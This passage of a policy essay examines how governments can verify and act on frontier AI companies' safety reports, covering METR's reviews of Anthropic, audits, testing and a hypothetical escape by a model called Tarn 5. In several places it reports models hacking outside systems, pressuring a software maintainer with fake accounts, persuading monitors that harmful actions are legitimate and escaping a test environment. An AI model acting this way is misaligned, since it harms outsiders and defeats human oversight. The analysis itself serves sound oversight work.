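Penalties do little to stop a company from interpreting accurate facts in a flattering way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic called the intrusions "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not a sign of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from this claim, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration was real, but in its own published assessment Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned. Legislators with access to the transcripts could have judged the behaviour for themselves.

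Employees often know when a report is false or incomplete. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds exposed by someone other than management, employees exposed 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection doesn't cover an engineer who runs the data centre and notices an undeclared training run, although the state's general whistleblower law may. The July version of the FRONTIER bill let any member of the public file a confidential incident report but had no whistleblower protection, so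 an employee could have lost their job for filing one. The omission is strange, given that Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies could cite "multiple whistleblower accounts" to the Senate that year as a reason to legislate.

Whistleblowers may also become less useful as AI does more of the work. At Tarn, people read only 35 per cent of the changes to training code before the company used them. Employees cannot report a problem in the other 65 per cent if none of them has seen it.

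### METR's review of Anthropic

The most detailed public example of an outsider checking a frontier company's report comes from METR. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models, as they stood on 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities or severe hidden misalignment, and that the company's safeguards would probably remove much of the remaining risk. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

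The reviewers worked from the company's internal version, which included passages missing from the public one. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but did neither. The reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

METR agreed that the risk was low. But the reviewers put this down mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and much less to safeguards or alignment training, as the Japanese journalist Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports. The reason matters because it affects how long the reassurance lasts. Let w be the chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a the chance that it could carry this out, and m the chance that the safeguards would miss it. The risk is then

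w × a × m.

Suppose, with invented figures, that w is 5 per cent, a is 1 per cent and m is 50 per cent, so the risk is 0.025 per cent. If the next model is as well behaved and the safeguards are as good, but a rises to 40 per cent, the risk becomes 1 per cent, forty times as high. An official who had read only that the risk was low would have no warning of the increase.

The reviewers were harsher about Anthropic's methods, which they did not think would reliably have detected a higher risk. For example, Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities as a stand-in for a model's ability to evade its internal monitoring. The benchmark missed tactics that had since appeared in real incidents, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Some of those incidents also involved severe misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances, which Anthropic had considered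 unlikely.

The reviewers also read passages missing from the public version. These gave examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded, and they led the reviewers to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested and that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier. The reviewers recommended that Anthropic publish four of the missing items and have people try to defeat the whole monitoring system.

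METR's main criticism was therefore that Anthropic could not know as much as it needed to. The public version was also incomplete, in a way that made the company look somewhat safer. An auditor reading documents can discover both problems but can't supply evidence the company never collected.

METR reached similar verdicts on a separate risk, that AI would automate research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative response, an error that would be hard to spot without the survey data. METR still agreed with the conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

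In November METR published findings based on much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason to withhold it from the public, but a poor reason to withhold it from a government that can store it securely.

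### Who pays the auditor?

METR did this work because Anthropic gave it access. Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York does. The signatories of the September accord are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The July version of the FRONTIER bill would go further by requiring large developers to have a yearly audit and very large ones to also retain a licensed private verification organisation for continuing assessment. That organisation would have to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding grounds for emergency action. These private firms would do nearly all the checking, because the bill gives the official who receives the reports no power to demand documents.

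An audit against a weak standard is easy to pass. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 does not stop a company from publishing a framework that commits it to almost nothing. An auditor who checked the company only against that framework would have to pass it.

The other problem is that companies usually choose and pay their auditors. Financial auditing works the same way, with mixed results. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. It approved accounts that hid large debts and losses until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and set up a public board to inspect audit firms. Still, the board found that in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough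 evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks many difficult audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed this for a random group of factories in the experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured some of the emissions to check their reports. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment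 alone.

AI companies could copy most of this. They could pay a levy into a common fund, and an authority could use it to assign the auditors and repeat a sample of their tests. Anthropic wants a pooled fund or government money to pay for evaluators in the long run. Since neither exists, it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models and safeguards. According to Akinai, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture may do the work well, but with that much at stake in the partnership, it has a strong reason not to upset Anthropic, much as Andersen did with Enron.

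Being a non-profit does not by itself make METR independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges argues that, by the standards for accountants, METR's staff would probably have to step aside because of their social ties to people at AI companies. METR has acknowledged strong ties of this kind, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. The objection about ties is serious but hard to act on. Most people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies or have friends there, so a strict rule would leave few people qualified to do the audits.

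There may already be too few people qualified to do this work. METR has six people working inside Anthropic, and keeps them apart from its other staff to protect Anthropic's secrets. Similar teams at five frontier laboratories would need 30 people, which seems achievable, but they would have to come from a small field. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in the pilot that METR ran for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so much of the industry already depends on one organisation.

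Reviews also take time. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed the sections on chemical and biological risk in Anthropic's February report. It received 110 pages of extra material and asked more than 70 questions over two months. By the time SecureBio published its review in July, Anthropic had finished Mythos 5, a more capable model than the one in the report. An annual audit might be a good check on a company's honesty and procedures, but it will often describe models that the company has already replaced.

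### Government testers and resident evaluators

A government that tests a model itself doesn't have to rely on the company's figures. If Tarn reports that its model broke into the test network in 7 of 20 attempts, and official testers succeed in 15 of 20, either Tarn has understated the result or its testers didn't try hard enough. Either way, the government needs to know what the model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so at least one government can do this work on a useful scale.

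Testing can also reveal behaviour that the developer hasn't seen. In July 2026 the institute discovered that models in its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the test. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute published an incident report, and both it and Anthropic have since analysed why the model did this. Outsiders can compare the two accounts, which they could not do if only the developer had the evidence. The incident is also a reason for governments to test carefully, since a government test put members of the public at risk.

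But a test is better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. Before Mythos 5 came out, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, with access through Anthropic's programming interface and a little extra information. The tasks could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information from Anthropic to be confident. Tests are also weaker evidence when models suspect they are being tested, which is a problem for the kind of oversight that AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses.

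Evaluators inside a company can get some of the information that METR lacked. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside companies, and Trahan's revised FRONTIER bill would place independent evaluators at the largest laboratories. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, gives some idea of what this might involve. The six METR staff have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. They can watch how the company trains a model and whether its safeguards work, but they don't see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, the design of the models. Withholding the design seems reasonable, because METR also works with Anthropic's competitors and rarely needs to know the design to judge risk.

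Such evaluators could catch all three kinds of failure at Tarn. They could look up the result of the monitoring test, find the second test that Tarn left out, and suggest a type of violation that Tarn hadn't thought of. Under the October terms, METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, and makes the final decision about what falls into those categories. METR may say publicly how much access it had. A statute could give the final decision to an official, and prevent a company from ending the arrangement after a bad review.

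Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors keep permanent teams inside the largest banks. But after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to review its supervision, and his 2009 report found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks they worked in. Evaluators who spend years beside a laboratory's staff may also come to share their assumptions, so a government should rotate them and have a separate team repeat some of their work.

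### Chips and electricity

Some facts about a company also appear in other people's records. Suppose that Tarn spent 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, training Tarn 5. At the speeds assumed earlier, its reported 3 × 10^26 operations would have needed

3 × 10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 96,000 chips.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling (an assumed figure), the reported chips would use about 135 megawatts. Suppose the manufacturer's sales records show 250,000 chips going to Tarn, and the electricity company recorded a steady 350 megawatts. Those two records are consistent with each other, but the report accounts for less than half of the chips and electricity. The other 154,000 chips could have completed an undeclared run of 4.8 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days.

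They could also have been answering customers' questions, which uses the same chips and electricity. An official can see from records of this kind that something needs explaining, but the explanation has to come from Tarn's logs. The records won't help an official judge the quality of Tarn's safety tests. And if Tarn rents chips abroad, its own government may not be able to get the records.

Officials should collect these figures from the seller and the electricity company, because an AI company that falsifies its report can also falsify the supporting documents. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in Asian bank accounts, probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. For part of that time, EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank in Singapore whether the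 money was there.

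## What can governments do with the reports?

Suppose a report is accurate and alarming. On a Friday evening in April 2027, Tarn Laboratories discloses that its unreleased model, Tarn 5, got out of a test environment the day before. The model entered the network of a company that supplies software to hospitals and copied several passwords before Tarn's staff cut it off. Tarn does not know whether the model left anything behind. It plans to release Tarn 5 in three weeks.

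Officials now have to understand the notice, question Tarn, warn the hospitals, test the model, find out why it escaped and decide whether to delay the release.

### Reading the notice and asking questions

If Tarn reports to California, the notice goes to the Office of Emergency Services. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the office to receive incident reports and summaries of catastrophic risk, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). For comparison, the same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan pet rescues during evacuations.

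Two people can easily read the quarterly summaries from five companies, but together they work only about 80 of the 168 hours in a week. If an AI company calls on a Friday night, someone else at the office will answer, and that person probably won't know what to ask about the company's test environment.

The federal government has better experts but not much more money for them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the annual budget of CAISI (since renamed to include "Super Intelligence") at $10 million. That is about 7 per cent of the $140 million in chip time needed for a single training run of 10^26 operations. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now runs it as well. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked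 to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will politicise the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring more funding.

| Body | Published resources |
|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | $10 million a year |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | About eight times CAISI's budget; more than 100 technical staff |
| AI Office, European Union | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work on AI |
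| Office of Emergency Services, California | 2 positions and $618,000 a year for SB 53 (proposed) |
| Department of Justice, California | 8 positions and $2.2 million for SB 53 (proposed) |

In June a House committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress will still have to appropriate the money separately.

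Whoever reads the notice will want to see Tarn's logs, but CAISI can only ask for them. The president could demand them under the Defense Production Act, if the courts agreed that the act extends that far, and California's attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation. Of the bills in Congress, the SAFE AI draft would give the government the fastest access, because its evaluators would already be working at Tarn and could look at the logs that night. The July version of the FRONTIER bill gave its new official no power to demand documents. Under MONITOR, the regulator could get answers without a subpoena by refusing to approve a model's release until Tarn supplied them, but this would work only for a model that Tarn wants to sell.

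### Warning the hospitals

Issuing a warning requires the least new law. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can tell hospitals to change their passwords and look for signs of an intruder. California's emergency office, which oversees the state's cybersecurity centre, could pass on the warning the same night.

Officials may hesitate to warn the company the model entered because the notice is confidential, and they may not know which company it is if Tarn's lawyers left out the name. A reporting law should therefore require the name and explicitly allow officials to warn anyone at risk without asking the developer first. Officials should also tell the other frontier developers, because if Tarn 5 escaped through a flaw in widely used testing software, other companies' models could escape the same way.

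### Testing the model and finding the cause

CAISI could test Tarn 5 if Tarn agreed. Under the SAFE AI draft, the government would test it with or without Tarn's consent. Hashim and colleagues report that MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER bill rely instead on independent verification organisations. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also leave testing to outside evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that these evaluators would not need a licence.

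Testing for a rare behaviour takes a lot of computing. If Tarn 5 tries to escape in one run out of 200, the chance that 50 test runs include at least one attempt is

1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%.

The testers would need about 600 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Tarn's models typically work for nine hours without supervision, so the runs would take 5,400 hours in total. Testers could finish within three weeks by running many copies at once, if they had enough chips.

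Finding the cause is harder, and no one is responsible for doing it. The FBI investigates break-ins, but it looks for a culprit, and no one at Tarn meant to attack a hospital supplier. California's attorney general would ask whether Tarn broke the state's law. Neither has much reason to work out why the test environment failed or why the model ignored signs that it had left that environment. Evaluators inside the company could do this under the SAFE AI draft, but they might have approved the test environment a month earlier and would then be investigating their own mistake.

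### Holding up the release

The federal government can currently stop a release only by using laws written for other purposes, such as the export control that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June. California can fine Tarn, but its AI law doesn't let it block a model. The European Commission can order a company to restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it, but it would struggle to control what Tarn's staff in America do with an unreleased model.

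All three of the main bills in Congress would give the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models.

| Rule | Who tests the model | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Present US law | CAISI, if the company agrees | Export controls |
| FRONTIER bill, revised | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator |
| MONITOR bill | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator, by withholding approval |
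| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators | A federal judge |

A separate bipartisan bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", as reported in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

Anthropic's draft sets the highest bar for blocking a model. A judge in Washington could prohibit a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The journalist Shakeel Hashim writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that this arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous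 model than it is today. One advantage of the draft is that, under it, a judge would have made the government explain its reasons for the June shutdown.

Whether the bar is too high depends on what a halt costs. Let p be the chance that releasing the model now will cause damage L, and c the cost of each week of delay. If a halt of T weeks would let Tarn find and fix the fault, it is worth ordering when

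pL > cT.

Suppose L is $1 billion, p is 5 per cent, and a delay costs Tarn and its customers $20 million a week. A two-week halt then costs $40 million and prevents $50 million of expected damage. The halt is worthwhile, but a judge would be unlikely to call a 5 per cent chance an imminent threat. On the same figures, 19 of every 20 such halts would prove unnecessary, and companies could fairly complain if officials were able to extend them at will. Congress could let officials order a short halt on moderate evidence but require them to convince a judge to extend it.

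The SAFE AI draft comes closest to having the first half of this. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and Hashim and colleagues say that the Secretary of Commerce would have it almost as soon as the bill became law. Most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which is long enough for Tarn to complete six consecutive 90-day training runs before the evaluators arrived.

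### Transparency first, or standards first?

Supporters of reporting disagree about whether a government should collect reports before it sets any rules. Those who favor waiting argue that officials do not yet know what a good rule would be. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises California for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes disclosure as a way to gather the information that later policy will need. Ziosi and colleagues take the same view of SB 53, but add that AI regulation should not end there. They agree with the Reason Foundation about starting with disclosure, but probably not about what should follow.

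Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders in September that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, which they wanted the government to write rather than the companies. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, which seldom sign the same letter. In arguing against making SB 53 a national standard, Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Governor Newsom's own remark that the law "does a little, not enough".

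They argue that a reporting law leaves the company free to continue doing what it reports. Tarn could report every quarter that its monitor misses more violations and that fewer people check its code without breaking any rule, as long as it followed its own published framework. Public embarrassment might make it improve, but the public does not see confidential reports.

The events of 2026 partly support the case for transparency first, because evidence changed what legislators were willing to propose. Within five months of the Hugging Face intrusion, members of Congress had proposed three bills that included a power to block models, and Jacobs cited models that "hack other companies' systems" as a reason for hers. However, the public learned of that evidence from the victim and from companies that chose to disclose it, while California's reporting system had yet to publish anything.

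The sequence is also slow. If Congress passed the SAFE AI bill in the middle of 2027, most of its measures would start around the end of 2028, nearly two and a half years after the intrusion that helped inspire it. Waiting for evidence is a much better policy when the government can act on it quickly.

If standards must come first, an agency with $10 million a year would probably write them by copying the companies' existing practices, and they could be out of date within months. The revised FRONTIER bill avoids these problems by having no binding federal standards, but it still lets the regulator block a model, so a developer could not know in advance what might lead to a block.

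A government could set binding standards now for protecting valuable files and keeping a test machine off the internet, because engineers already know a good deal about both. Nobody knows how reliably a monitor should catch a deceptive model, or how much AI research a company can safely hand over to AI. For those questions, a government should require reports first, and the law should already give the regulator the power to set a standard once it has learned enough.

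The SAFE AI draft includes such a power for automated research. Hashim and colleagues quote one provision that would let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", and another that would let it require a specified level of human oversight. Neither would work without regular reports. At Tarn, the share of research computing used by autonomous AI rose from 18 to 31 per cent in one quarter. If CAISI had set a limit of 25 per cent, it would have needed to see that share, calculated the same way each time, to know that Tarn had exceeded the limit.

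### Near misses and crash investigations in aviation

Other industries have had to report their dangers for decades, so there is some evidence about what reporting achieves. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn TWA's.

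The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme the next year. Pilots did not trust it, because the FAA could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. NASA has no power over pilots. Its staff remove the names, look for patterns and send out alerts. They have received more than two million reports.

That scheme is voluntary, though the limited protection from penalties gives pilots a strong reason to use it. But airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents. The board is independent of the FAA, whose own rules or inspectors may have contributed to a crash. It can subpoena records but cannot change rules, only make recommendations. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to it. Recipients have adopted more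 than 80 per cent of the board's recommendations. The board has about 400 staff and a budget of around $140 million, 14 times CAISI's.

Flying became far safer over the same decades, but better engines, cockpit warning systems and training also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reporting. Reports also failed to prevent the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. Investigators found in existing records that helicopters and airliners had come close near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had this data and could have moved the helicopter route before the crash, but did so only afterward.

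Frontier AI companies could adopt the separation between investigator and regulator fairly easily. A small board with subpoena power could find out why Tarn 5 escaped and ask why an official evaluator had passed the test environment. The rest of the comparison with aviation is weaker. Removing names protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands much better than it protects one laboratory among five. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson that takes investigators a year or two to learn is still useful, but Tarn might have replaced Tarn 5 several times by then. And no crash, however disastrous, threatened the whole aviation system while investigators worked.

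### Factories and toxic chemicals

The Toxics Release Inventory is a better test of compulsory reporting. Congress created it in 1986, two years after gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law requires American factories with at least ten employees that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical to report each year how much of it they release, but it does not require them to release less. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes each factory's figures.

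Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45 per cent. Investors seem to have noticed the first figures. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that the companies listed lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures were published. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

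Some of the fall happened only on paper. Factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that drops in reported pollution did not always show up in the air. Factories that fell below the threshold also stopped reporting, even if they still released a good deal. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this could explain up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same were true nationally, the 45 per cent fall would shrink to

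45 × (1 − 0.4) = 27 per cent.

Part of what remains must be due to other laws, especially the stricter Clean Air Act of 1990. The inventory probably reduced pollution, but by much less than the headline figure.

Better evidence comes from drinking water. Since the late 1990s American water companies have had to give their customers an annual report on contaminants, but only the larger ones have to mail it. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared larger and smaller suppliers in Massachusetts in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). They concluded that the mailed reports cut the larger companies' violations of water standards by 30 to 44 per cent. The reports could refer to violations because binding standards already existed, so the study shows that disclosure can make a standard work better, but not that it can replace one.

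In both cases people outside the government could act on what they read. Investors sold shares, neighbours complained, and customers could compare this year's water with last year's. Only the officials who receive a confidential report from Tarn can act on it. This is a good reason to publish figures that would not help an attacker or a competitor, such as the proportion of planned safety tests that a company completed before release. But AI companies have no common unit like pounds of lead. Two laboratories can measure the same ability with different tests and get different results, so the public could not rank them until someone standardised the tests. People also care more readily about a factory near their home than about a model.

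### The board that investigated hackers

The United States has already tried to copy the aviation board for cybersecurity. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work in 2022 with part-time members from government and the security industry. It had no full-time investigators like those who study plane crashes and no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

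The board still achieved a lot in its best-known review. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. In September, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. Two months later it admitted to the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct its public account until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft accepted responsibility and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

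Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, since the government was both the victim and one of its largest customers. A frontier company that sold nothing to the government would risk much less by refusing. If it did refuse, a board without subpoena power would have to rely on what the victims knew.

The board's other weakness was that it existed by presidential order. On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members, ending their unfinished investigation into how Chinese hackers got into American telephone companies. Presidents can weaken an agency that Congress created, but they cannot lawfully abolish it on their own. CAISI lacks even that protection, and its critics fear it is being weakened. Congress would need to create an AI investigation board by statute and give it its own staff and the power to demand records. Even then, a president who disliked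 the board's findings could leave its seats empty.

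## Can small developers be made visible too?

An investigation board can demand records only from a company it knows about. Officials can name the five or so frontier labs, but nobody has a list of small developers. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted just over three million public models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, at the start of September 2026. Most are probably harmless variations on other developers' models. Their uploaders include students, start-ups and hobbyists in many countries, and they can use pseudonyms.

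This wouldn't matter much if small developers could only build weak models. But there are several cheap ways to get a capable one.

### How small developers get capable models

The easiest way is to start with a model that someone else has paid for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train it. If the weights of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples were published, adapting it with 1 per cent of its training computing would take 3.6 × 10^23 operations, or about $500,000 of chip time at the price assumed earlier. Removing the safeguards would cost far less. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*, so they fit on a pocket-sized drive.

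A small developer can also train its model on a larger model's answers, which people in the industry call distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. For a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, the training takes

C ≈ 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

That is about 530 chip-hours, or a little over $1,000, plus the cost of generating the answers. On a test of graduate-level science questions where guessing gets 25 per cent, a model of this size distilled from R1 got 62.1 per cent, against 71.5 per cent for R1 itself. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters got only 33.8 per cent.

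These scores probably overstate the smaller models' abilities, since the models may do well on particular tests and worse elsewhere. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation cuts the computing needed several-fold but less than tenfold. The company being copied may also notice. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that members of Congress want federal guidance on stopping foreign companies from doing this. A frontier developer's reports could therefore reveal something about the smaller companies that copy its models.

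Finally, a group of developers can split one training run across many machines connected by the ordinary internet. Home connections are so slow that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 with the simplest method would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Newer methods compress the data that machines send and let each machine run up to 500 steps between exchanges. The company Prime Intellect used such methods to train its INTELLECT-1 model with 6 × 10^22 operations.

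The largest training runs spread across the internet used about a thousandth of the computing behind the largest models of 2025. These runs have been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade. They could still grow large enough to cross a regulatory threshold. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. In 100 days, a network of that size could perform 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a fifth of the American threshold. Officials would then have to decide which of the thousands of volunteers was the developer. For now, these projects are easy to find because they advertise for volunteers.

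### How a fixed threshold ages

A reporting threshold of 10^26 operations covers fewer of the developers who can build a given kind of model as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years a developer can match today's 10^26 model with

10^26 / r^t

operations. With r = 3, this comes to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years.

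Threefold is a cautious rate. One study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the requirement halved every 8.4 months, or a factor of 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

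| Yearly fall in computing needed | Operations that match today's 10^26 model after three years | Chip time at today's assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 1.25 × 10^25 | $17 million |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5 million |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^23 | $140,000 |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 8 × 10^20 | $1,100 |

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where *The Closing Window*'s author also works. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at successive models that reached the same score with less and less computing, and takes a weighted average of the trends. The weights were subjective and other ways of averaging give different rates, so 60× is better read as an upper bound than as a forecast.

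The estimates differ so much because companies keep their training compute secret and researchers have few models to compare. Evidence also suggests that small developers gain less from better algorithms than large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual improvements in small experiments and found that their benefit grows with the size of the training run. For very small runs of 10^16 operations, better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 over a decade, less than the gain from better chips.

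But *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compared finished models and found the largest savings below the frontier, where the computing needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Part of that drop came from techniques specific to one developer or model. Officials should give more weight to the comparison of finished models, because a model is equally dangerous whether its developer saved computing through a better algorithm or better data.

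Cheaper chips further increase the number of possible developers. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year, or 3.3 times as much after three years. If rental prices fall at the same rate, the $140,000 in the table becomes about $42,000 in three years.

These figures all concern the cost of training a model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a finished model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Competition between sellers can also lower that price, so *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks separately at open-weight models, which anyone can run, to estimate how much of the fall comes from better technology. Running costs do not affect whether a model crosses a threshold that counts training operations, but they do affect how much a small group could do with a dangerous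 model once it had the weights.

By the end of 2029, a threshold of 10^26 operations will probably still cover the frontier labs, but it will miss a growing number of developers who can build models as capable as those labs' current ones. A legislature could keep lowering the threshold to include these developers, but officials would then have more reports to read.

### Fifteen officials or two hundred

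Suppose an official works 2,000 hours a year. Six frontier companies, with 5,000 hours of review each, need

6 × 5,000 / 2,000 = 15 officials.

If 10,000 small developers also have to report and each gets only 40 hours, they need

10,000 × 40 / 2,000 = 200 officials.

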